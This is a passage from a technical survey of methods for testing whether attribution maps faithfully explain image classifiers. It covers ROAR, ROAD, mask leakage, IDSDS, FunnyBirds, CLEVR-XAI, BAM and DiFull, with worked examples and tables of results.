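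Blücher and colleagues found that dropping patches and diffusion inpainting had closely matching effects on a transformer's output and internal features, which also gives some support to inpainting. A dropped patch leaves no painted-in evidence, so the high output under inpainting in that experiment probably came mostly from the visible regions. However, they removed regions at random, whereas the map in the husky example removes all of the relevant background.

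Dropping patches also has limits. It removes whole patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so it cannot test finer differences between maps, and the positions of the remaining patches still reveal the shape of the gap. Because models are ordinarily trained on complete images, a small set of patches could in principle fall outside the training distribution. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a transformer with half the patches missing, and it behaved much like the original. The same training changed the ResNet-50 considerably, so convolutional networks require either an imperfect filling or a retrained model.

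## Tests that train the model on images with missing parts

Several tests of attribution maps avoid out-of-distribution images by training a network on images with missing parts. Some train a new network from scratch, while others adjust the one being explained.

### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has five steps:

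1. Train a network on ordinary images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring pixels.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this for other shares of pixels, and compare the results with those for a random choice of pixels.

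Lower accuracy is better, because it means that removing the highlighted pixels left less information about the class.

Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (species of birds). They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels, removing five different shares of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, and then repeated the test keeping those pixels and removing the rest. This gave 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness but notes that the computation it requires has kept most applications small.

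When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar look.

They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless variables first. Removing variables in this order without retraining soon lowered the accuracy of a linear model, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, its accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless variables were gone.

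### Common methods did no better than a random order

The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and does not depend on any network. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both start from 15 gradient maps, each computed on a noisy copy of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

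| Order of removal | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random order on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every share of pixels removed, but in their results Guided Backprop did slightly better than random at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad, without the squaring, often did worse still. On Food-101, accuracy was 82.9% after 90% of the pixels were removed in the order given by SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with 84.5% on intact images.

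These results do not necessarily mean that the maps were wrong. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the worse-than-random scores and traced them largely to negative attributions. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the class, usually because it is evidence for another class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative ones stay in the image, where they can still be informative. In one of their examples, the negatively scored pixels of a handwritten 7 form something like a 1, and a new network can learn that this shape indicates a 7.

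In their test on handwritten digits, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels. Integrated Gradients found informative pixels, but not all of them. Keeping only the tenth it ranked highest gave 99.0% accuracy, while removing the 90% it ranked highest still left 97.0%. Removing pixels at random left 78.6%, so the method would seem to fail if judged only by the removal of its top-ranked pixels.

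Some results from Hooker and colleagues support this account. Squaring a map makes strongly negative pixels rank as high as strongly positive ones, and this alone moved all three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring alone does not explain the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, although Hooker and colleagues had found little difference between the methods with this version of the test. Part of their argument is circular, because they had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first and they count its first place in their small-scale experiments as a sign that the test works. They also filled removed pixels with the value Integrated Gradients used as its reference, which may have helped that method.

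### Mask leakage

Another problem is that a new network can learn from the removed area itself. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so ROAR covers the object with a flat colour. The new network can then solve the task by detecting which side the flat area is on. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the map gets the worst possible score.

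Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this mask leakage with mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. For a class $C$, a mask $M$ that marks the removed pixels, and the filled image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The terms on the right have different sources:

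- $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The test is meant to measure this.
- $I(C;M)$ is what the mask alone reveals about the class.
- $I(C;M \mid x')$ is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image.

If the filling has a recognisable colour, the mask can be recovered from the image, so $I(C;M \mid x')$ is zero and nothing offsets the leakage. In the left-or-right example, the mask supplies the full 1 bit needed to name the side, and the remaining pixels add no information.

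The leakage can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network on the full images.

Leakage raises accuracy whichever pixels the test removes, so it lowers a map's score when the test removes the top-ranked pixels first and raises it when the test removes the lowest-ranked first. With a fixed filling colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four variants when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, but best when the lowest-ranked were. Across eight attribution methods, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of -0.01.

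### ROAD

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD, short for "remove and debias", to hide the mask. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

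Pixels filled by this noisy linear imputation were much harder for a trained network to detect than pixels filled with a fixed colour. The two removal orders also produced more similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.61 after retraining. Retraining changed the rankings less, too. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the test removed top-ranked pixels first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when it removed them last.

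ROAD skips retraining and uses the original network, which cut the time to evaluate Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Rong and colleagues found similar results on the larger photographs of Food-101. Agreement between versions of a test is desirable, but the versions can also agree because they share a bias.

### Blurring a map can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests tend to reward blurry maps. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing a message without access to its source cannot add information about the source. Let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method, $X$ for the image and $A$ for the map. If someone turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde{A}$ without consulting the network or the image, then

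$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Blurring is processing of this kind. If it improves a score, the improvement cannot come from added information about the network.

Song and colleagues prove that such an improvement is possible with a two-pixel example. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals pixel 1, so pixel 2 is useless for predicting it. A variable $Z$, which is 1 or 2, determines which pixel the map ranks higher, and the test removes that pixel. The processing step replaces the scores $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

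| Map | Scores | Pixel removed | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $Z = 1$ | (2, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| Original, $Z = 2$ | (1, 2) | 2 | 100% |
| Processed, either $Z$ | (3, 3 - $\varepsilon$) | 1 | 50% |

The processed map is the same for every $Z$, so it contains no information about the network. Yet it always gets the best score, while the original gets it only half the time. This is because the processing happens to favour the pixel that determines the label. If it favoured pixel 2, the score would get worse. A more basic problem is that if a badly trained network relied on pixel 2, the faithful map would be (1, 2), and ROAR would give it the worst score.

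To see whether real maps behave this way, Song and colleagues blurred maps slightly with a Gaussian filter. They tested nine kinds of map on three image datasets, with three different fractions of pixels removed, for 81 comparisons in total. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Another filter, which replaces each pixel's score with the highest score nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

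These counts alone do not prove the tests are biased, because smoothing can make a map more accurate without adding information. If each score is the pixel's true contribution plus a random error, averaging neighbouring scores cancels some of the error and can improve the ranking of the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) report in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that smoothing significantly improved some methods in tests they designed to measure faithfulness.

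Comparing two random masks avoids this difficulty, since neither depends on a network. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half the pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was 0.71 for scattered pixels and 0.28 for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 0.62 and 0.05. Removing scattered pixels leaves some of every part of the bird visible, whereas removing a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

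At 90%, the shape of the mask alone therefore made a difference of 57 percentage points. On Birdsnap, another bird dataset, the three basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested differed by only about 4 points at 90%. They also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of these two methods probably comes from the shape of their masks. In the data from Song and colleagues, the smoothness of a method's masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

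Song and colleagues still consider the tests usable, but they advise researchers to report the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. This matters for new methods that aim to produce cleaner maps, because a good ROAR score could reflect that smoothness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, a version of Integrated Gradients, and evaluates it with localisation tests and a test designed to limit leakage, as well as with retraining.

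### Checking the tests with spoiled maps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) evaluates such tests by replacing growing shares of an attribution map with random noise, from none to all. A sound test should rank the resulting maps from least to most noisy.

The F-Fidelity test fine-tunes the network once on images with random parts missing. Fine-tuning continues training an existing network instead of starting from scratch. Because the masks do not depend on any attribution method, they cannot reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked region, but never more of the image than was missing during fine-tuning.

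The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking of spoiled Grad-CAM maps and the correct ranking when the test removes top-ranked pixels. The signs are adjusted so that 1 is a perfect result. R-Fidelity uses the same partial removal without fine-tuning.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | -0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | -0.99 | -0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | -0.20 | 1.00 |
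| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to mask leakage and possible difficulties in retraining. A bias toward smooth maps cannot explain it, because adding noise makes a map less smooth. ROAR did better with maps from SmoothGrad-Squared (0.66 and 0.83), and all four tests gave the correct order when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

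Partial removal was enough to tell an attribution map from noise on Tiny-ImageNet, while fine-tuning made a clear difference on CIFAR-100. However, a test that meets this minimum requirement may still be unable to rank two good attribution methods.

### Fine-tuning once and deleting single patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, went further and deleted only one part of the image at a time. They call their measure the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS. It divides each image into 16 patches and works as follows:

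1. Fine-tune the network on the training images, with one random patch blacked out in half of them.
2. Compute an attribution map for a test image and add up the scores within each patch.
3. Delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the patch scores and the falls in the logit.
5. Average the correlations over all test images.

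Like the images used in fine-tuning, the test images are either intact or missing exactly one patch. The deleted patch is chosen at random, so its position contains no information about the class. If $C$ is the class and $M$ is the mask, then $I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = 0$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about the mask.

An example with four patches shows the calculation:

| Patch | Fall in logit | Attribution | Rank by fall | Rank by attribution | Squared difference in rank |
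|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With $n$ patches and no ties, the rank correlation depends on the sum of the squared differences:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods on the ImageNet validation set. For an ordinary ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with random noise as its reference scored highest, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, Integrated Gradients with a black reference 0.196 and RISE 0.131. Even the best method ranked the patches only slightly better than chance, which has an expected score of 0.

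The squared SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients scored only 0.075 in IDSDS, although it had easily beaten ordinary Integrated Gradients under ROAR. The two tests treat negative evidence differently. If a patch counts against the correct class, deleting it raises the logit, so a good map should rank it last in IDSDS. Squaring the attributions can move that patch to the top. Under ROAR, removing the same patch can improve a map's score, because the patch may give a retrained network useful information.

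The ranking of methods was very stable. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random noise and with blur instead of black, the rankings correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the original. Picard and colleagues found much less stable rankings for ordinary deletion, but they compared up to eleven replacement values and did not adapt the network to them. Changing the number of patches from 16 to 4 or 64 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together for a useful comparison.

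Hesse and colleagues name three limits. First, the score ignores differences within a patch. Second, fine-tuning takes time (about seven hours for a ResNet-50) and might change the network. Third, deleting one patch at a time misses the combined effects of patches, such as when either of two patches is enough to predict the label.

The falls in the logit are themselves an attribution map, made by occlusion, so a method that deleted the same 16 patches one by one would score a perfect 1. IDSDS therefore measures how well other methods approximate this definition of a contribution. A method based on another reasonable definition, such as the Shapley value, can score lower without being wrong.

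### Models built to explain themselves

Two of the models that Hesse and colleagues tested produce attribution maps as part of their normal calculation. For each class, BagNet-33 scores many regions of the image separately, each 33 pixels wide, and averages the scores. Its map shows the individual scores. A B-cos network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the input values, with weights that depend on the image. Its map shows the terms of that sum.

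BagNet-33 scored 0.797, far above every other model, and the B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 0.314. Much of the gap comes from BagNet's design, in which deleting a patch changes only the regions that overlap it, so the map predicts the effect well. In a B-cos network, deleting a patch also changes the weights applied to the rest of the image, and the original map does not show this change.

BagNet scores highly partly because a map describes most of what this model computes. The test also suits BagNet especially well, because deleting one patch at a time does not show how parts of an image work together. BagNet's simplicity reduces its accuracy. After fine-tuning, it classified 68.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 75.8% for the B-cos network.

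IDSDS uses only the order of the patches, so doubling all of a network's logits would not change it. This removes the main obstacle that Nourelahi and colleagues found to comparing models with deletion and insertion. Among ordinary networks, deeper ResNets scored lower. Most attribution methods also scored lower on a vision transformer, and higher on the older VGG-16, than on ResNet-50. Removing the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, improved the scores of all the methods tested.

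### Is it still the model being explained?

ROAR computes the maps from one network and measures the accuracy of others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, they say, either those pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information.

ROAR can make a faithful map look bad if the new network learns from features that the original network ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by the road, and a faithful map highlights the road. ROAR removes the road from every picture and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the cars themselves, so accuracy hardly changes. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is found only in the highlighted pixels. This matches faithfulness only if the original network used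 that information.

IDSDS avoids the mismatch by computing the maps from the same fine-tuned network that it tests. It remains uncertain whether the results apply to the network before fine-tuning. Hesse and colleagues found that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they gave the correct class, compared with 0.133 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The two versions' Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and a sample of internal units responded to nearly the same images in both versions.

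This is good evidence that the two networks use similar features, but they react differently to missing patches, which is what the test measures. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, the original ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of the images correctly and the fine-tuned one 54.0%. These figures don't show whether the fine-tuned network is simply less disrupted by black squares, as intended, or has learned to make more use of the rest of the image.

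Fine-tuning changed the ranking of attribution methods only moderately. The scores with and without it had a rank correlation of 0.89, although the top method for ordinary networks changed from Grad-CAM to Integrated Gradients with a noise reference. Deleting one patch in 16 is also mild compared with what Jain and colleagues did. They removed half the patches in training, and this altered their ResNet-50 considerably.

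Cai and colleagues also limit the change, by freezing the network and retraining only its last layer, which turns the internal features into class scores. They use a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the usual training time, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. The network cannot learn new features, but it can still give more weight to features it previously ignored. For example, a network that relied on roads but had also learned to detect wheels could then come to rely on the wheels instead.

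## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers can also set up cases in which they know at least part of the correct attribution before computing any map. They can control what information the images contain, control which parts of an image can affect an output, or damage a trained network and check that its maps change. The strength of such a test depends on whether the network had to use the planted evidence or merely could have.

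### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) describes BAM, a dataset made by cutting objects out of MS COCO images and pasting them onto photographs of places. It has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears in each kind of scene 1,000 times, which gives 100,000 images in which neither the object nor the scene is a clue to the other.

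One ResNet50 was trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene, and both were then checked to see what they relied on. The table gives the accuracy of each model.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the object classifier must use the object and the scene classifier must use the scene. This evidence does not depend on any attribution map, and localisation tests on ordinary photographs lack it. It does not show that the scene classifier ignores the objects completely, so Yang and Kim test only relative importance. A pasted dog, for example, should matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier.

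Their model contrast score measures this difference. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average the scores of the object's pixels over all correctly classified images. If this average is $G(f_o)$ for the object classifier and $G(f_s)$ for the scene classifier, then

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

A method that only highlights conspicuous things would give the dog the same score for both classifiers, so its contrast would be 0. A second measure, the input dependence rate, uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of images in which the dog gets a lower score than the scenery it covers gets when the dog is absent.

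Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution maps, while Guided Backprop gave similar maps for both classifiers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence, though the plain gradient had low contrast.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers that differed in how many of the scene classes contained a dog. When only the bamboo forests had a dog, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had one, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy, but Guided Backprop kept showing the dog's outline.

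For a third measure, Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's logits were almost the same as without it. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much higher scores than the scenery it covered. Yang and Kim count these as errors, but they kept only the positive scores in each map. If some of the dog's pixels raise a logit and others lower it by the same amount, a correct map contains high positive scores even though the dog has no net effect.

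"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" does not guarantee that a method that does well on BAM will do well on natural images, but it says a method that fails an easy test can be expected to fail harder ones too. That expectation is reasonable for a gross failure, such as giving the same map to two classifiers with different tasks. BAM results are weaker evidence of small differences between methods, because the pasted objects have cut edges and take up an unusual amount of the picture.

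### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI uses questions to control which object an explanation should highlight. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes 10,000 generated images of three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface. Each object has a random position, colour, size, shape and material. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the sphere, and the rendering program supplies its exact mask. The correct region in an image changes with the question, so a method can't succeed just by finding the most eye-catching object.

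The dataset has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones. The network, a small model called a Relation Network, answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues compare its maps with the masks in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the energy-based pointing score with a mask in place of the box. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask has pixels, and measures the share of them that lie inside it:

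$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap M|}{K}, \qquad K = |M|$$

If the sphere covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The table shows average results for correctly answered simple questions. In the last column, attribution on any object counts as correct.

| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
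| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

When Integrated Gradients missed the target, its scores fell almost entirely on other objects. Grad-CAM put most of its score on the empty background, which contains no information about the answer. Part of Grad-CAM's error comes from its coarse heatmaps, since its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 for large targets.

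Complex questions compare or count objects, or ask about their positions, so several objects can be relevant. Arras and colleagues built several masks for each question by following the steps of the program that generated the question. On questions that don't involve counting, 0.82 of LRP's score fell inside the strictest mask, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.15 for Grad-CAM.

These scores are close to the best each method can do, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well they scored on the test. Someone explaining a new model has no ground-truth masks to choose settings with. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the dataset's average colour as its reference, but only 0.27 with black, the usual choice. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its creators recommend. LRP has many possible combinations of rules, and Samek,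 one of Arras's colleagues on the paper, is also one of LRP's inventors.

The network almost certainly has to use the target object to answer questions about its colour, because nothing else in the picture shows that colour. But the object's shape could also be visible in its shadow, which the mask leaves out. When Arras and colleagues kept only the colour questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 instead of 0.85 and Grad-CAM's stayed at 0.09, so the shadows probably made little difference.

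The network must also identify the object the question refers to by comparing pairs of locations. Pixels on other objects may therefore contribute to the answer, so a perfectly faithful map could score below 1. Arras and colleagues leave open whether any method could reach 1. The ranking may also be specific to this network, which has only 12 layers and processes only images whose background is irrelevant to the answer.

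### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each species is a different combination of designs for these five parts. A test can remove a bird's beak by rendering the bird again without it, which leaves no hole in the picture.

A bird with no beak would still be out-of-distribution for a network that had only seen complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so they treated all the matching species as equally correct during training.

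The five parts contain more information than the task needs. There are nine tails and six pairs of wings, which make 54 combinations for 50 species, so these two parts alone identify many of the birds. An accurate network could ignore the beak, and a map that also ignored it would be right. Hesse and colleagues deal with this by measuring importance on the network itself. They remove each part in turn, record how far the logit falls, and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between these falls and the map's scores for the parts. Their single-deletion score rescales the average correlation to run from 0 to 1:

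$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1 + \bar{\rho}}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.75 means a correlation of 0.5.

Another of their measures, target sensitivity, tests whether maps for different classes differ in the right way. Suppose the bird in the picture shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. The map for A should then score the beak and tail higher than the map for B does, and the map for B should score the wings and feet higher. A random map would get half of these comparisons right.

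| Method | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ViT | Target, VGG16 | Target, ResNet-50 | Target, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Grad-CAM did well on VGG16, but on ResNet-50 its scores barely correlated with the measured importance of the parts. On the vision transformer (ViT), it ranked the parts fairly well but did not distinguish between classes. A method's result on one architecture is therefore poor evidence of how it performs on others. Small gaps in the table mean little, because training the same network twice changed the deletion score by up to 0.03.

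ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers using similar patches from training images, had a deletion score of 0.24, so it tended to rank the parts in the reverse of their measured order. BagNet, whose class score is an average over small regions, had the best overall result of the 24 combinations of network and method.

Like IDSDS, the deletion score does not measure the combined effects of parts. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because an attribution map also gives each part a single score.

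BagNet also came out far ahead in IDSDS, which uses ImageNet photographs, and this is some evidence that the results carry over to natural images. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed. They still advise testing methods on natural images as well.

### Labels computed from a formula

Other datasets aim to fix how much each object matters, as well as which ones do. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, drew images with simple shapes and computed each label from the number of circles, squares and crosses. In one version the label is

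$$y = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3$$

where $g_i$ is the number of shapes of kind $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They argue that a network that predicts $y$ accurately must have learned these weights, so every pixel of a shape should receive its kind's weight.

A network can often produce the right labels without learning the intended rule. In one classification task, the label is 1 if $n_1 - 0.5\,n_2 \ge 0$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of two kinds of shape. One dataset for this task allows at most two shapes of each kind in an image, so the label is 0 only if the first kind is absent and the second is present. Replacing the weight 0.5 with 0.1 would give exactly the same labels, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the weight 0.5.

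The formula for $y$ constrains the network more tightly, because the network's output has to change by the right amount with each count. But the network could count squares by their corners, and a faithful map would then leave out the rest of each square. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked their ground truth against maps from LIME, but this check is valid only if LIME is faithful.

### Mosaics and disconnected cells

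Controlling the network avoids having to guess what it learned. The starting point for these tests is the grid pointing game, which arranges photographs of different classes in a mosaic, often 2 by 2. For the class of one cell, the score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in that cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

In a 2-by-2 mosaic, a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one is supposed to score 1. The test needs no boxes or masks. Researchers use photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, to make it more likely that each cell contains the evidence for its own class and little for the others.

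Even if a network classifies each photograph confidently on its own, its score for one class may still depend on other photographs in the mosaic. Rao and colleagues show a mosaic with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The second dog also raises the network's score for the first dog's breed, because the two have similar fur and features. A faithful map should highlight both dogs, but the grid pointing game counts highlighting the second as an error.

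Their alternative, DiFull, makes such influence impossible. It runs the network's convolutional layers on each cell separately and gives each cell its own copy of the final classification step, so the class score for the top-left cell depends only on that cell. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to test whether a method wrongly attributes the top-left cell's score to the bottom-right cell.

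The next example reduces each cell to one value of a single feature map that responds to butterflies. The class score for the top-left cell is that cell's value, so its gradient is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to get a weight of 1/4, then multiplies every value by that weight.

| Cell | Picture | Feature value | Gradient | Value × gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
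| Top left | butterfly | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | bus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | piano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | butterfly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each value by its own gradient assigns all the attribution to the correct cell, so $L = 4/4 = 1$. Grad-CAM gives $L = 1/2.5 = 0.4$ because it assigns as much attribution to the second butterfly as to the first. This is a definite error, since the second butterfly cannot have affected the score.

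Rao and colleagues found the same pattern with VGG19 and ResNet152. Gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class. RISE did poorly because pixels inside and outside the cell share the same random masks. But Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, whereas RISE's creators used 8,000 for ResNet50, so some of the error may be noise that more masks would remove.

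DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The convolutional layers process the whole mosaic, and only the final step is separate for each cell, so some information can pass between cells. The methods did about as well on DiPart as on DiFull.

In the ordinary grid pointing game, most gradient methods did little better than a uniform map, while Grad-CAM did well. Grad-CAM has an easier task because it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients at that layer, it located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM.

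DiFull guarantees only that pixels outside the cell have no influence. A method that spread its scores evenly over the right cell would get full marks without finding the butterfly. The photographs and the learned weights are real, but nobody uses a network wired this way.

Grad-CAM's error depends on the network's architecture. The final step of an ordinary ResNet averages each feature map over the image, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. The error matters for networks that treat positions differently, such as the Relation Network in CLEVR-XAI. The questions in that test are about one object among several, and averaging the gradient discards much of the information about which one.

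### Networks built by hand

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set all the weights of a small convolutional network themselves. Its early layers detect small patterns, and its later layers combine them by logical rules. For example, an image might belong to a class if a certain pattern appears in a particular place, or if it appears in exactly one of two places.

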